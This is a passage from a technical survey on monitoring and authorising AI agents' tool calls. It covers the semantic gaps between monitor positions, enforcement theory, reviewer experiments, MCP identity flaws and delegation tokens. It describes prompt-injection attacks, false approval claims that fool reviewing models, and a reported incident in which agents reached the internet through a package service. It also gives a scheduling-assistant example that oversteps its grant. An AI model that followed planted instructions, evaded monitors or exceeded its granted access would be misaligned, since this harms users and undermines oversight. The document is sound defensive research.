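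*Process Out-Grafting* (Srinivasan, Wang and colleagues, 2011) takes the opposite approach and moves the suspect process, while it is running, into the monitor's virtual machine, where ordinary debugging tools can follow it without translation. Whenever the process needs a service from the kernel, the system forwards the request to the original machine. Moving the process removes the gap for its own instructions. Its open files and network connections stay with the original kernel, which the method does not attempt to monitor.

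### The end-to-end argument

Work on computer networks gives a more general reason why lower layers are not sufficient on their own. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions can be complete and correct only with the knowledge and help of the application at the end points. A network may offer a partial version of such a function to improve performance, but the application still has to do its own check.

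"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The network can check every packet and resend any that arrive damaged. But the file can also be damaged on disk, in either computer's memory, or by a bug in the copying program. To be sure the copy is correct, the receiving program has to read the file back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents), and compare it with the original's. Programmers at MIT relied instead on a network that checked packets on each link between gateways. One gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. These errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printed listings by hand.

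Some of the other examples are closer to the problem of judging an agent. A network can remove the duplicate it creates when it sends a packet twice. If the application sends the same request again because it received no reply, the network treats the two as different messages, and only the application has the information to identify them as the same request. A network can also confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender usually wants to know whether the recipient acted on it.

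Low-level checks are still useful. Saltzer and colleagues describe a case in which a network should encrypt all traffic even though applications already encrypt their own. The network's encryption guards against a misbehaving program that deliberately sends out information it should keep private. An application cannot guard against its own misbehavior, so the two layers of encryption serve different purposes. A sandbox around an agent has a similar justification. It can enforce a limit that holds for every task, such as "no connections to the internet", without knowing what the task is.

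Saltzer and colleagues also warn that designers must identify the ends carefully. In a live telephone call, the ends are two people who can ask each other to repeat a word, so the network should not delay the conversation to repair every packet. In a recorded message, the listener can't ask, so accuracy matters more than delay. With an agent, the person who made the request and the system on which the action takes effect are better candidates for the ends than the model. The model has the conversation and chooses the action, but it may have misunderstood the request, and an attacker may be steering it. For the cancelled job, the ends are the user, who knows which job they meant, and the cluster, which records who owns it. The call between them contains neither fact.

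### Why the gap is wider for agents

Conventional computers have layers, and each layer works with different concepts. An operating system can control which folders a web browser may write to, but it can't sensibly decide which cookies (small files that identify a visitor) the browser should send to which website. The browser makes that decision because it keeps track of websites and the operating system doesn't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents lack such layers. An agent turns a request in ordinary language directly into a low-level action, with no intermediate level at which a rule about the request would naturally apply.

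An agent's actions also vary more than the operations a formal policy usually covers, which are a fixed set such as the system calls of one operating system. An agent may combine command-line tools, programming languages, web services and graphical interfaces as it goes, in sequences of any length. The rules people want to impose also contain words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on the situation. Formal policy languages cannot express them.

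Virtual machine introspection works on an honest guest because the kernel's source code defines what each byte means, so translation is laborious but has a right answer. An agent has no equivalent definition that maps "cancel my job" to abc123. The weak semantic gap therefore remains for agents even when there is no attacker and the model is working as intended.

Introspection tools also protect the kernel's code from modification, since their translations depend on that code. This protection achieves less for agents. Planted text can redirect a model without changing the model or the harness, so a monitor could confirm that all the software was intact while the agent followed an attacker's instructions.

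The position paper's claim applies to some tools more than others. A developer can create an enforcement layer by giving the agent a narrow tool, such as one that cancels only the current user's jobs. The call then conveys more about the intended action, and ordinary code can check who owns the job. That check still can't determine which of two jobs the user meant. Developers also have to build narrow tools before the agent needs them, and an agent that also has a general-purpose shell may not need to use them.

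### One deletion from five positions

When the agent deletes abc123, a check receives different information depending on where it is placed. The reviewing model here is set up as Anthropic describes, without access to tool call results.

| Position | What it receives | What it cannot establish from that |
|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | A connection to the cluster, with its time and size, and the request itself if the proxy can decrypt the traffic | Which user and task the connection serves |
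| Operating system | The program that opened the connection, the account it runs under and the files it opens | Which tool call or conversation led to the connection |
| Tool gateway | The tool's name, the argument "abc123", and the name and version of the client program | What the user said and how the agent arrived at "abc123" |
| Reviewing model | The words "cancel my job" and the proposed call | Whether abc123 was in the list of jobs, and whose job it is |
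| Agent | The user's words, the list of jobs and the call it has composed | Which job the user had in mind, if more than one would fit |

Context increases from the top of the table to the bottom, and so does the influence that a misled agent or planted text can have on it. The agent writes the call that the gateway examines. The call may be a mistake, but the agent cannot misrepresent it, because the gateway forwards the same tool name and argument that it checked. If the agent attached an explanation saying that the user had named abc123, the gateway could not check whether that was true.

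Combining records from several monitoring positions helps fill the gaps only if the records can be matched. Suppose the gateway logs a deletion and the proxy logs a connection to the cluster one second later. If a single agent is making one call at a time, the two entries probably belong together. If 50 agents share the same harness and the same account, the operator can't tell from the times alone which call opened which connection. A shared identifier in both logs would link them, provided the agent could not choose or alter it.

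Even perfectly combining the context held by every component would leave gaps, because the user's intention may not be recorded anywhere, including in the agent. Context that one component already has only needs to reach another by a trustworthy route, but some context does not exist in the system until somebody asks the user or the action takes effect.

### Five kinds of missing context

The gaps in the table reduce to five questions: who asked for the action, what they wanted, where the values in the call came from, what the action will do, and what came before and after it. Answering one seldom answers another, and each answer can change the right decision about abc123.

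A monitor outside the agent can lose the identity of the person who made a request. The cluster receives a set of credentials, and the gateway receives the name of a client program. If a company runs one agent service for all its staff under a single account, a request from the owner of abc123 looks the same as a request from a colleague. Chen and Noble described this loss for a monitor that works below the level at which users are defined.

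Suppose the gateway could verify that the request came from the owner of abc123. "Cancel my job" would then rule out deleting a colleague's work, but it would not show which of the owner's jobs to delete. A longer transcript might settle this if the user had mentioned a name or date earlier, but otherwise only the user could say which job they meant.

A monitor outside the agent loses information about where values came from. The string "abc123", for example, carries no record of its source. Browsers handle a similar problem with scripts, but those mostly come from explicit web addresses, so a site can state which sources it accepts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the source of an instruction to an agent is much harder to establish. The model's output doesn't show which part of its input it drew on. Even knowing the source would not be enough, because a digital signature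 can prove who wrote a document, but not that its contents are correct or safe to follow.

**An outside monitor may lack the information to predict what an action will do.** Depending on the state of the cluster, the same call to delete a job may harmlessly remove one that finished yesterday or destroy all the results of one that has run for a week without saving them. For a shell command, the gateway may see only the name of a script, whose effects depend on its contents. The operating system can observe those effects, but only in small pieces as they begin to happen. In the OpenAI incident, the agents used requests to the package service to reach the internet.

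A monitor outside the agent can miss what came before and after an action. Deleting one job may be within the agent's instructions, but deleting forty in a minute probably isn't, even though each call looks the same on its own. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable until the agent does one after the other. Jain and colleagues identified this limit in introspection, where a single snapshot of memory cannot reveal a violation that spans several operations. Their example is data waiting to leave the machine. By then the kernel no longer records which program produced it, so a snapshot may not show that anything is wrong.

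Whether a monitor should allow an action can also depend on what the agent does next. An agent might delete abc123 to restart it with corrected settings, and a monitor that blocked the deletion would be stopping a repair. But the restart is only a plan when the monitor has to decide, and the agent may fail to carry it out. The monitor can use a record of earlier calls to see what has already happened, but it has to rely on what the agent says about the next step.

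## How much does missing context cost in principle?

Missing context makes some policies impossible for a monitor to enforce, and for others it forces the monitor to trade off false blocks against missed violations. Both limits have exact mathematical forms.

### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program one step at a time and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, even if they remember everything the program has done. A policy *P* is a safety property if every run σ that violates it contains a point of no return:

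if σ ∉ *P*, there is a step *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ,

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and once it has, refuse every attempt to send. This works only if mediation is complete, so the policy's definition of "send" has to cover every way of sending.

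"Every payment is followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because an agent that has paid but not yet confirmed can still comply, so no point in the run makes a violation irreversible. The monitor can stop the agent but cannot make it confirm. If the monitor allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block a run that would have complied. The same problem arises with the agent that deletes abc123 in order to restart it.

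Adding a deadline turns the payment rule into a safety property, but this is of limited help. If the deadline is counted in the agent's steps, the monitor can satisfy the rule by halting the agent just before the deadline expires, but the payment remains unconfirmed. If the deadline is counted in seconds, it will pass even if the monitor halts the agent. Schneider makes this point about rules that limit how long a system may deny someone a resource.

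Restrictions on information flow fail for another reason, which is that they compare one possible run with another, as Dongol's definition of a leak does. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Wednesday when that appointment is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but the assistant leaks information because the day it offers depends on why the user is busy.

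The rule is therefore that any two runs with the same request and the same free and busy times must disclose the same thing. Because the rule compares runs, no single run can violate it. A monitor that examines runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm will thus detect no violations, however capable it is. The proof assumes that the permitted information leaves the assistant some choice about what to disclose, as it does here. Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models, which approved the individual actions almost every time but flagged the leak when they saw both runs together. A monitor could prevent the leak by blocking every message once the assistant has read the reasons, but it would also block harmless replies.

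### Holding an action back

A monitor can do better on the payment rule if it can edit the stream of actions as well as stop it. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) modelled monitors that can suppress actions, insert them, or do both, and called the last kind edit automata. An edit automaton must be sound, meaning its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning it preserves the meaning of any run that already complied.

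An edit automaton enforces the payment rule by holding the payment while the agent carries on as if it had gone through. When the agent issues the confirmation, the automaton releases both actions, and without a confirmation it never sends the payment. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for runs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any policy about single runs by withholding actions until the run so far is legal.

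This extra power comes entirely from the monitor's ability to delay actions. If the monitor must pass on each legal action before it sees the next one, and the agent may attempt actions in any order, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker pointed out in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that some actions cannot be delayed. For example, a monitor cannot withhold an email and report it as sent if the program needs the reply to continue.

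Their analysis of programs that never stop also shows that the wording of the payment rule matters. If one confirmation covers all earlier payments, an edit automaton can enforce the rule. If each payment needs its own confirmation, payments may overlap so that one is always unconfirmed. Such a run can comply with the rule, but the monitor can never safely release the actions it holds, because there is no point at which every payment so far has been confirmed. Agents can also benefit from delay where it is possible, and Hempel and colleagues' monitor holds some actions for this reason.

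### When actions cannot be undone

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. The monitor decides before each action, using the actions already taken, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. The first theorem assumes that these answers are always correct. A deterministic monitor can then enforce a policy, without ever interfering with a compliant run, exactly when three conditions hold:

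- the policy permits at least one run;
- it is a safety property;
- the monitor's memory is sufficient to recognise every permitted beginning of a run.

In Ray's model, the monitor's memory consists of a finite set of states, some stored values and a counter for each item, such as each payee. This is enough to enforce a daily spending cap per payee if a trusted clock supplies the date. The monitor cannot enforce the payment rule, because it must allow a payment that will be followed by a confirmation, and it cannot yet distinguish that payment from one that won't be. This remains true even if the monitor can substitute a different action or decide at random.

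A richer rule language would make policies harder to check. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A program can always answer that question for a restricted language whose counters only rise and are compared only with fixed limits. That language can still express spending caps and bans on sending after the user revokes access.

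"Delete only the jobs the user meant" is a safety property, because a wrong deletion violates it immediately and nothing later can undo the violation. A monitor could therefore enforce the rule perfectly if it had correct information about which jobs the user meant. The theorem assumes the monitor has this information. In the case of the cancelled job the monitor lacks it, so it will make errors.

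### The best possible trade-off

Ray's second theorem concerns how few errors a monitor can make with the information it has. Let *I* be everything the monitor receives before it decides. For each rule, let β be the miss rate among forbidden actions and α the false-block rate among permitted ones. The frontier is the lowest α that any rule using *I* can achieve without exceeding a given β.

A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best rule. For each value of *I*, the monitor computes the ratio

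*L*(*I*) = P(*I* | forbidden) / P(*I* | permitted)

and blocks the calls with the highest ratios, going down the list until misses are within the target. It may need to choose at random among calls exactly at the cut-off. No rule that uses the same information can beat this frontier, whether it is a larger model or a committee of models. The second look that Anthropic added to its reviewer is subject to the same limit if both looks receive the same text. It can bring the reviewer closer to the frontier but not past it.

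More information never makes the frontier worse, because the best possible rule can ignore what it does not need. A particular reviewing model, however, may perform worse when it has more text to read. Even for the best rule, more information improves the frontier only if it helps separate forbidden calls from permitted ones.

The theorem assumes a single decision, a fixed mix of calls, and a monitor whose choices do not affect the information it receives. The frontier describes what is possible when the probabilities are known, but a real operator has to estimate them.

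### A worked example

Suppose a gateway receives 1,000 identical calls to delete a job, and users authorised all but 50 of them. If the gateway has only the call to go on, *L* equals 1 every time and it can do no better than block a random share. The frontier is then α = 1 − β. To miss only 10% of the unauthorised calls, the gateway has to block 90% of all calls, including 855 authorised ones.

Suppose the enforcement layer also receives a trustworthy signal, "the user named this job", with 90% of authorised calls and 10% of unauthorised ones. *L* is 9 for a call without the signal and 1/9 for a call with it, so the best rule blocks calls without the signal first. The rule still misses 10% of unauthorised calls, but false blocks fall from 855 to 95.

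| Rule | Authorised calls blocked (of 950) | Unauthorised calls allowed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 50 |
| Block 90% of calls at random | 855 | 5 |
| Require the signal, when it is honest | 95 | 5 |
| Require the signal, when the agent can forge it | 95 | 50 |
| Block everything | 950 | 0 |

Even with an honest signal, about two-thirds of the blocked calls are legitimate, because unauthorised calls are rare. Compared with allowing everything, the rule prevents 45 bad deletions but also blocks 95 legitimate calls. That is worthwhile if a bad deletion does more than about twice as much harm as a false block. To halve the remaining misses, the gateway would have to block half of the calls that carry the signal, which would raise false blocks from 95 to more than 520.

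An agent that can forge the signal can attach it to all 50 unauthorised calls. They all get through, while the 95 authorised calls without the signal remain blocked. This is worse than allowing every call, which also misses all 50 but blocks no authorised calls. The result is consistent with the theorem, because forgery changes the mix of calls while the gateway keeps a rule designed for the old one. The operator could design a new rule, but an attacker who forged the signal in exactly 90% of unauthorised calls would make it equally common in authorised and unauthorised calls. *L* would then be 1 again, and the gateway would be back to blocking at random.

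An honest signal can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies a signal that estimates how much an action depends on the user's words and how much on outside text. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to pay Alice. The payment is authorised whether the agent gets Alice's account number from the user or looks it up with a banking tool.

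In all 24 constructed cases of this kind, the action looked more like an attack when the required value came from a tool result instead of the user's message. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an action the user had not authorised. A threshold that flagged none of the legitimate actions missed most of the unauthorised ones. Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct the signal from its published description, so the original software might behave somewhat differently. But the problem would remain for any signal of this type, because legitimate work often depends on information the user did not supply.

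### How real reviewing models compare

Ray first tested reviewing models with almost no context, withholding the conversation and all tool output. Twenty-three models scored 132 instructions from a later version of AgentDojo, of which 97 were user tasks, treated as permitted, and 35 were attacker goals, treated as forbidden. The models ranked a forbidden instruction as riskier than a permitted one 66% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

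Ray then turned the scores into decisions by setting each threshold with a method that uses examples of forbidden instructions to keep the expected miss rate below a target. The guarantee holds if forbidden actions in use are statistically similar to those examples. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of forbidden instructions but blocked 78% of permitted ones. With a 5% target, the method made every model block everything, which reflects the small number of forbidden examples more than the quality of the models.

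Long tasks make calibration harder. To keep the risk of any miss in an *H*-step task below δ, the basic method uses a target miss rate of δ/*H* per step. For a 20-step task and a 10% overall risk, that is 0.5% per step. At that target, the method blocks everything if it has fewer than 199 forbidden examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing by *H*, but it requires a sample of whole tasks that resemble future ones.

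To isolate the value of context, Ray built 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same instruction. The instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A reviewer that saw only the call would score 50% at picking out the unauthorised case. When the source was included, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.7%, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter model stayed at 50%. All three had the same information, so the differences come from how well each model used it. The cases were artificial, with clearly labelled sources, and an agent's real history would be messier.

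False context had a large effect in the opposite direction. When Ray added a short, false claim of prior approval to the forbidden instructions, misses rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 models tested. For Gemma-2-9B, they rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three models were inconclusive.

Ray also gives a bound of δ + *H*η on the risk for the whole task when an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step. With an η of 20 percentage points, the bound reaches 100% within five steps, so it guarantees nothing. An operator can restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, but only with a proven upper limit on η that is smaller than δ/*H*. Testing a few false statements cannot establish such a limit.

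### When a block changes what happens next

The frontier theorem treats each decision as separate, but an agent that is blocked may give up, ask the user or try something else. Ray shows why this matters with a small example in which two agents each take two steps. For both agents, the first action is forbidden with probability *q*, and if the monitor allows it, the second is always harmless. If the monitor blocks the first action, agent A's second action is still harmless, but agent B's is forbidden with probability *p*. The monitor's score carries no information about either action.

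A monitor that must never miss has to block the first action of both agents. It can then let A continue, but it has to block B again. The expected number of false blocks is 1 − *q* for A and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) for B. If *p* and *q* are both 5%, that is 0.95 for A and 1.9 for B, twice as many. The two agents behave identically without a monitor, so no amount of data from unmonitored runs could show how many false blocks to expect.

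A designer who has a complete, finite model of how the agent responds to blocks can calculate the best trade-off. Ray did this for an invented two-step task in which the agent tries again after a refusal. The second attempt always received the same score, but it was forbidden 60% of the time if the blocked call had looked risky and 2% of the time if it had not. With overall risk limited to 5%, a monitor that kept a record of the first call averaged 0.551 false blocks per task. A monitor that used only the current score and the step number averaged 0.863, and one with a single fixed threshold averaged 1.137. A monitor's record of its own refusals is therefore useful context, and the agent cannot forge it. No such model exists for a real agent, so operators have to run the agent with the monitor in place to measure the trade-off.

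Ray ran a small local agent through 949 AgentDojo attack cases with and without a reviewing model. A strict reviewer reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office workspace, where no attack succeeded even without a reviewer, the strict reviewer blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. A more lenient reviewer blocked 12% of calls overall and reduced successful attacks to 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

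In another run of 389 matched cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict reviewer and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes the five as proof that blocking can divert an agent into an attack that would otherwise have failed. But some of them may be noise, since the number of successful attacks without a reviewer fell from 45 to 38 between runs on the same cases.

In a separate live study of AttriGuard, Ahad and colleagues tracked what agents did after the first refusal. AttriGuard is a defence that tests whether an agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less influence. When that text conflicted with the user's request, the defence reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. After a block, some agents completed the authorised action and others never did. In the version tested, a block could also change whether a later sensitive call received the ordinary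 security check.

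## How does an outside monitor know whose action it is?

When a company's staff share one agent service, the credentials behind the request to delete abc123 don't show which employee is asking. Session binding links an action to the user, conversation and request that authorised it, in a way the monitor can verify. An agent can put any user's name on a call, so the monitor needs evidence that neither the agent nor text planted in its input could have produced.

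A monitor may be able to identify the agent program, the human user, the conversation or the particular request, but evidence that identifies one of these rarely identifies the next.

| What the monitor identifies | Typical evidence | What remains open for abc123 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent program | A service token, or a certificate for the running process | Which member of staff is using the agent |
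| The human user | A login, or a signature made with the user's key | Whether the user asked for anything in this conversation |
| The conversation | A session identifier that the server has linked to one user | Which message led to the deletion |
| The particular request | The identifier of a signed message | Whether "cancel my job" meant abc123 |

### What a service token proves

A service token is a secret that a program presents to show that it is an approved client. An agent service sends the same token whoever is using it, so the token identifies the program but not the user. Better ways of identifying programs have the same limit. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a standard called SPIFFE, under which infrastructure software inspects a running process before issuing it a short-lived certificate. A rogue program on the same machine can't obtain that certificate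 just by asking. But the certificate identifies only the process, which may serve the whole company.

Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as having identities of their own.

If an agent uses the user's own credentials, services record the agent's actions as the user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it in separate fields. The cluster could then check that the user owns abc123 and record that an agent deleted it. It still could not determine which conversation the deletion came from, because an agent may use one token for several tasks.

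### Authorisation reused for another caller

A server may check the user properly once and never again. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls the result caller identity confusion. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent sends its tool calls to a server, which holds the credentials for the service behind it, such as Slack. Once a user authorises the server, it stores the authorisation and runs later calls under it, no matter who sends them. A new caller can therefore use Slack without stealing a password, and Slack cannot detect the change because it receives valid credentials every time.

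To find out how common this is, Huang and colleagues built a program that analyses a server's source code. It finds where an incoming tool call starts to run code, then follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. On each path it looks for a check that applies to the current caller. If a check's effect is unclear from the code, the program starts the server, sends it a call and sees whether the call succeeds without fresh authorisation. In a test on 100 projects, it found 92.3% of the authorisation logic in Python code and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript.

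Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) were insecure. The study's breakdown lists 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group, so among the servers with a verdict the insecure ones were a slight majority. The breakdown also gives the type of failure, with some servers counted more than once:

- 1,279 had no authorisation check;
- 242 checked once, stored the result and reused it;
- 1,639 checked while running, but relied on shared memory or applied the check inconsistently.

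Popular servers were secure less often, with about 35% of those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (23 servers) being secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer.

These figures count a pattern in code, not the number of servers an attacker could exploit. An attacker also has to be able to reach the server, and many MCP servers run as local processes on one person's computer. Huang and colleagues checked 87 popular MCP-related projects for authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely, and found them in eight.

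They propose to fix this with a separate session for each connection. When a client connects, the server records the client's identity, its token and the connection, and checks every later call against that record. At the time, connections in the protocol began with a handshake, which was a convenient point to create the record. The July revision that removed sessions also removed this handshake, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument.

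The model usually writes those arguments, so a handle can pass through the same context as an attacker's text. The server therefore can't treat possession of the handle as proof of identity. It has to authenticate each request separately and check that the handle belongs to the authenticated user.

The change does reduce the older risk of session hijacking. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) defines this as capturing or predicting a session identifier to insert commands into someone else's session. In a replay attack, the attacker resends a captured message to make a tool run again. The security company Akamai lists protocol-level session hijacking among the risks that the new revision reduces or eliminates, but notes that application developers now have more of the responsibility for security. If a developer issues handles that are easy to guess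 and checks nothing else, the same kind of hijacking becomes possible in the application. There is little evidence on how often such attacks would succeed, since none of the three MCP security benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compared covers hijacking or replay.

A correctly authenticated call may still lack any link to the request behind it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an MCP tool call has no verifiable reference to the user's consent, the policy decision, or the chain of delegation that justified it. After a wrong deletion, an investigator could find the call in a log but be unable to tell which message led to it. A gateway has the same difficulty before the deletion, when this information would be more useful.

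### Signing every message

The *aiAuthZ* gateway supplies part of the missing link. It runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, and every user receives a secret key at enrolment. When a user sends a message, their client program computes a tag:

tag = HMAC(*k*, user ‖ session ‖ hash(message) ‖ nonce ‖ time)

Here *k* is the user's key, ‖ joins the fields, the hash is a short fingerprint of the message, and the nonce is a random value used only once. HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The process for "cancel my job" would run as follows.

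1. The user's client sends the gateway the message, the tag and the other fields.
2. The gateway computes the tag for itself and rejects the message if the two differ. It also rejects a message whose timestamp falls outside a set window, 300 seconds by default, or whose nonce it has already seen.
3. If this is the first valid message in the session, the gateway assigns the session to that user. From then on it rejects messages in the session from anyone else.
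4. The gateway makes this message the session's active message for a limited time.
5. The agent proposes to delete abc123. The harness sends the call to the gateway with its own service token, the session identifier and the identifier of the active message.
6. The gateway looks up the user who signed that message and applies the policy for that user. The policy covers which roles may use the tool, which arguments they may give it and how often they may call it.
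7. The gateway logs its decision and allows or refuses the call.

Each field in the tag prevents a different attack. An attacker cannot alter the message without changing its hash, or move it to another conversation without changing the session identifier. The nonce prevents the message from being used a second time. If a document contains the sentence "the owner has approved this", the agent may treat it as true, but the gateway will still have the same user on record.

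The scheme depends on keeping the key secret. If the signing program runs on the same machine as an agent with a shell, the agent may be able to read the key and sign its own messages. *aiAuthZ* assumes that this does not happen. The gateway also has a copy of every key, so a tag cannot prove to an outsider that the operator didn't forge it. A signature made with a private key that only the user holds could prove this, but it would make key management more complicated.

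The limits on sessions also have drawbacks. Once the active message expires, the agent needs a new one from the user, which is awkward for a task that runs overnight. A session that accepts only one user does not suit an agent in a team's chat channel. South notes that people with different permissions share a single context there, and that no popular protocol supports such agents.

### What the identity check contributes

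*aiAuthZ* tested its full gateway on nine cases from the live-agent exercise that its refusal test was based on, and compared it with simplified versions of two other designs. Seven cases concerned who had the authority to give an instruction, and two concerned resource exhaustion. The full gateway blocked all nine. A policy in the style of the Open Agent Passport checked tool arguments but not the sender of each message, and blocked four. Delegation tokens in the style of the Agent Identity Protocol, with no rules about arguments, blocked none.

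In the five cases that the argument-only policy missed, an impostor asked for something the real owner was allowed to do. The tool and its arguments were legitimate, so without knowing who sent the request, the policy had to either allow the call for both people or refuse it for both. The zero for delegation tokens is less informative because they are designed to work alongside a separate policy engine. *aiAuthZ* also rebuilt the logic of both alternatives instead of running the original software, so its comparison measures what each component adds in nine scenarios, not how the original systems perform.

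A second experiment ran live models on the same cases. The six models made seven dangerous calls in total, and the gateway blocked all seven. But in three of the nine cases, no model attempted anything dangerous.

*aiAuthZ* credits the gateway's result on AgentDojo's banking tasks to a list of known payees and acknowledges that identity contributed nothing. Under attack, the two models tested emitted seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. The gateway blocked all seven, but also blocked one legitimate payment. For one of the models, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 60% to 40%. Identity didn't help because the planted text manipulated an agent that was working for the real account holder, so every call carried the right user's identity. Any gateway with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

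### Authority that narrows at each step

A gateway that looks up the user works well within one organisation. It is harder to use when an agent hands part of its work to an agent at another company, because the second company's servers can't access the first company's records. A delegation token includes evidence of who the agent is acting for in the request itself.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes one such design, the Agent Identity Protocol. The token is a chain of signed blocks. The user's system signs the first block, which sets out the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the number of times that agents may pass the authority on. An agent that delegates work adds a block with its own signature and can only reduce what it received. If *S*ᵢ is the set of permissions in block *i*, a valid chain satisfies

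*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *S*ₙ,

so the last agent can never have a permission that an earlier one lacked.

In Prakash's example, a person asks an agent to research a topic. The person's system issues a token that permits searches and sending email, has a budget of 500 cents and expires after 30 minutes. The agent passes the job to a specialist and adds a block that removes the permission to send email, cuts the budget to 100 cents and gives the purpose as research on climate policy. The specialist presents the whole chain to a search server. The server fetches the public key of the person's system, verifies both signatures and confirms that the chain permits a search. If a planted instruction told the specialist to send an email, a mail server that checked the same chain would refuse.

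The protocol rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, while ordinary signed tokens without a chain stopped two-thirds. The 600 attacks were six kinds, each repeated 100 times, so they amount to six checks of whether the rules work as designed. The protocol added about 2.4 milliseconds to a delegation that took 2.7 seconds in total, so speed is not a serious objection.

Several parts of the token offer less protection than they appear to. The token sets a maximum budget but doesn't track how much the agent has spent, so another component has to do that. Every delegation must state a purpose, but the delegating agent writes it, and the server checks only that the field isn't empty. The stated purpose may help an auditor, but it isn't evidence of what the user wanted.

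Someone who captures a token may be able to use it until it expires. Otsuka and colleagues describe one remedy, a token bound to a key. The holder must sign each request with the key, so a stolen token is useless without it. It is harder for a user to cancel an agent's access early, because there may be no immediate way to notify every server further down the chain that accepts tokens. South suggests capping how many times an agent can use a credential, which at least limits the damage while the cancellation spreads.

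There is also no widely deployed standard for such chains. Otsuka and colleagues add that servers share no vocabulary for permissions, so a server may be unable to determine whether one company's "manage jobs" is broader or narrower than another's "delete jobs".

### When one agent instructs another

Agents also delegate within a single product, which can hide a guess from a monitor. Suppose the main agent guesses that "cancel my job" means job abc123 and tells a subagent, which has its own conversation, to delete it. That instruction appears where the user's message would normally be in the subagent's conversation. A reviewing model that compares the subagent's call with the message finds a perfect match, because the main agent's guess now looks like a user's explicit request to delete abc123.

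Anthropic therefore runs its reviewing model at both ends of a handoff in Claude Code. Before the subagent starts, the reviewer compares the proposed instruction with what the real user wrote. At that point it can still identify abc123 as the agent's own choice and refuse the handoff. The subagent's actions then go through the usual review. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its full action history, because planted text may have redirected the subagent after a harmless start. If the reviewer finds a problem, the system passes on the results with a warning.

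The check at the start is the stronger of the two because it can prevent the action. The return check happens after the subagent's actions have taken effect, and its warning works only if the main agent heeds it. But the check at the start evaluates an instruction before the subagent has decided how to carry it out. An instruction that looks reasonable at the handoff may later seem to authorise a specific action that the user would have refused. Anthropic reports error rates for its reviewer on individual actions, but none for handoffs.

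A delegation token would preserve part of the missing history, because a server could verify that the main agent, not the user, had signed the second block. But if both blocks permitted deleting jobs, the chain would be valid, and the server still could not detect that the user had never mentioned abc123.

### The right user and the wrong action

Suppose the owner of job abc123 asks an agent to summarise a log, but the log contains an instruction to delete the job, and the agent complies. Its call carries the identifier of a message the owner signed in their own session, and the owner has permission to delete the job, so every identity check passes. The *aiAuthZ* gateway has verified the text of the owner's request, but its policy doesn't use that text, so any call the agent makes while the message is active has the same authority. The paper acknowledges that only the rules on arguments and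 call rates constrain this kind of injection.

An agent's own mistakes get through in the same way, as when it picks the wrong one of the owner's two jobs.

In *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tie each call to both a user and a grant for the particular task. In their example, an assistant has standing access to a calendar, email and internal messages. Alice asks it only to find free meeting slots, and her grant covers only reading her calendar. The assistant reads the calendar, then searches her email for context, infers a conflict and sends a message to reschedule a meeting. Her standing permissions allow all of these calls, but the grant covers only the first.

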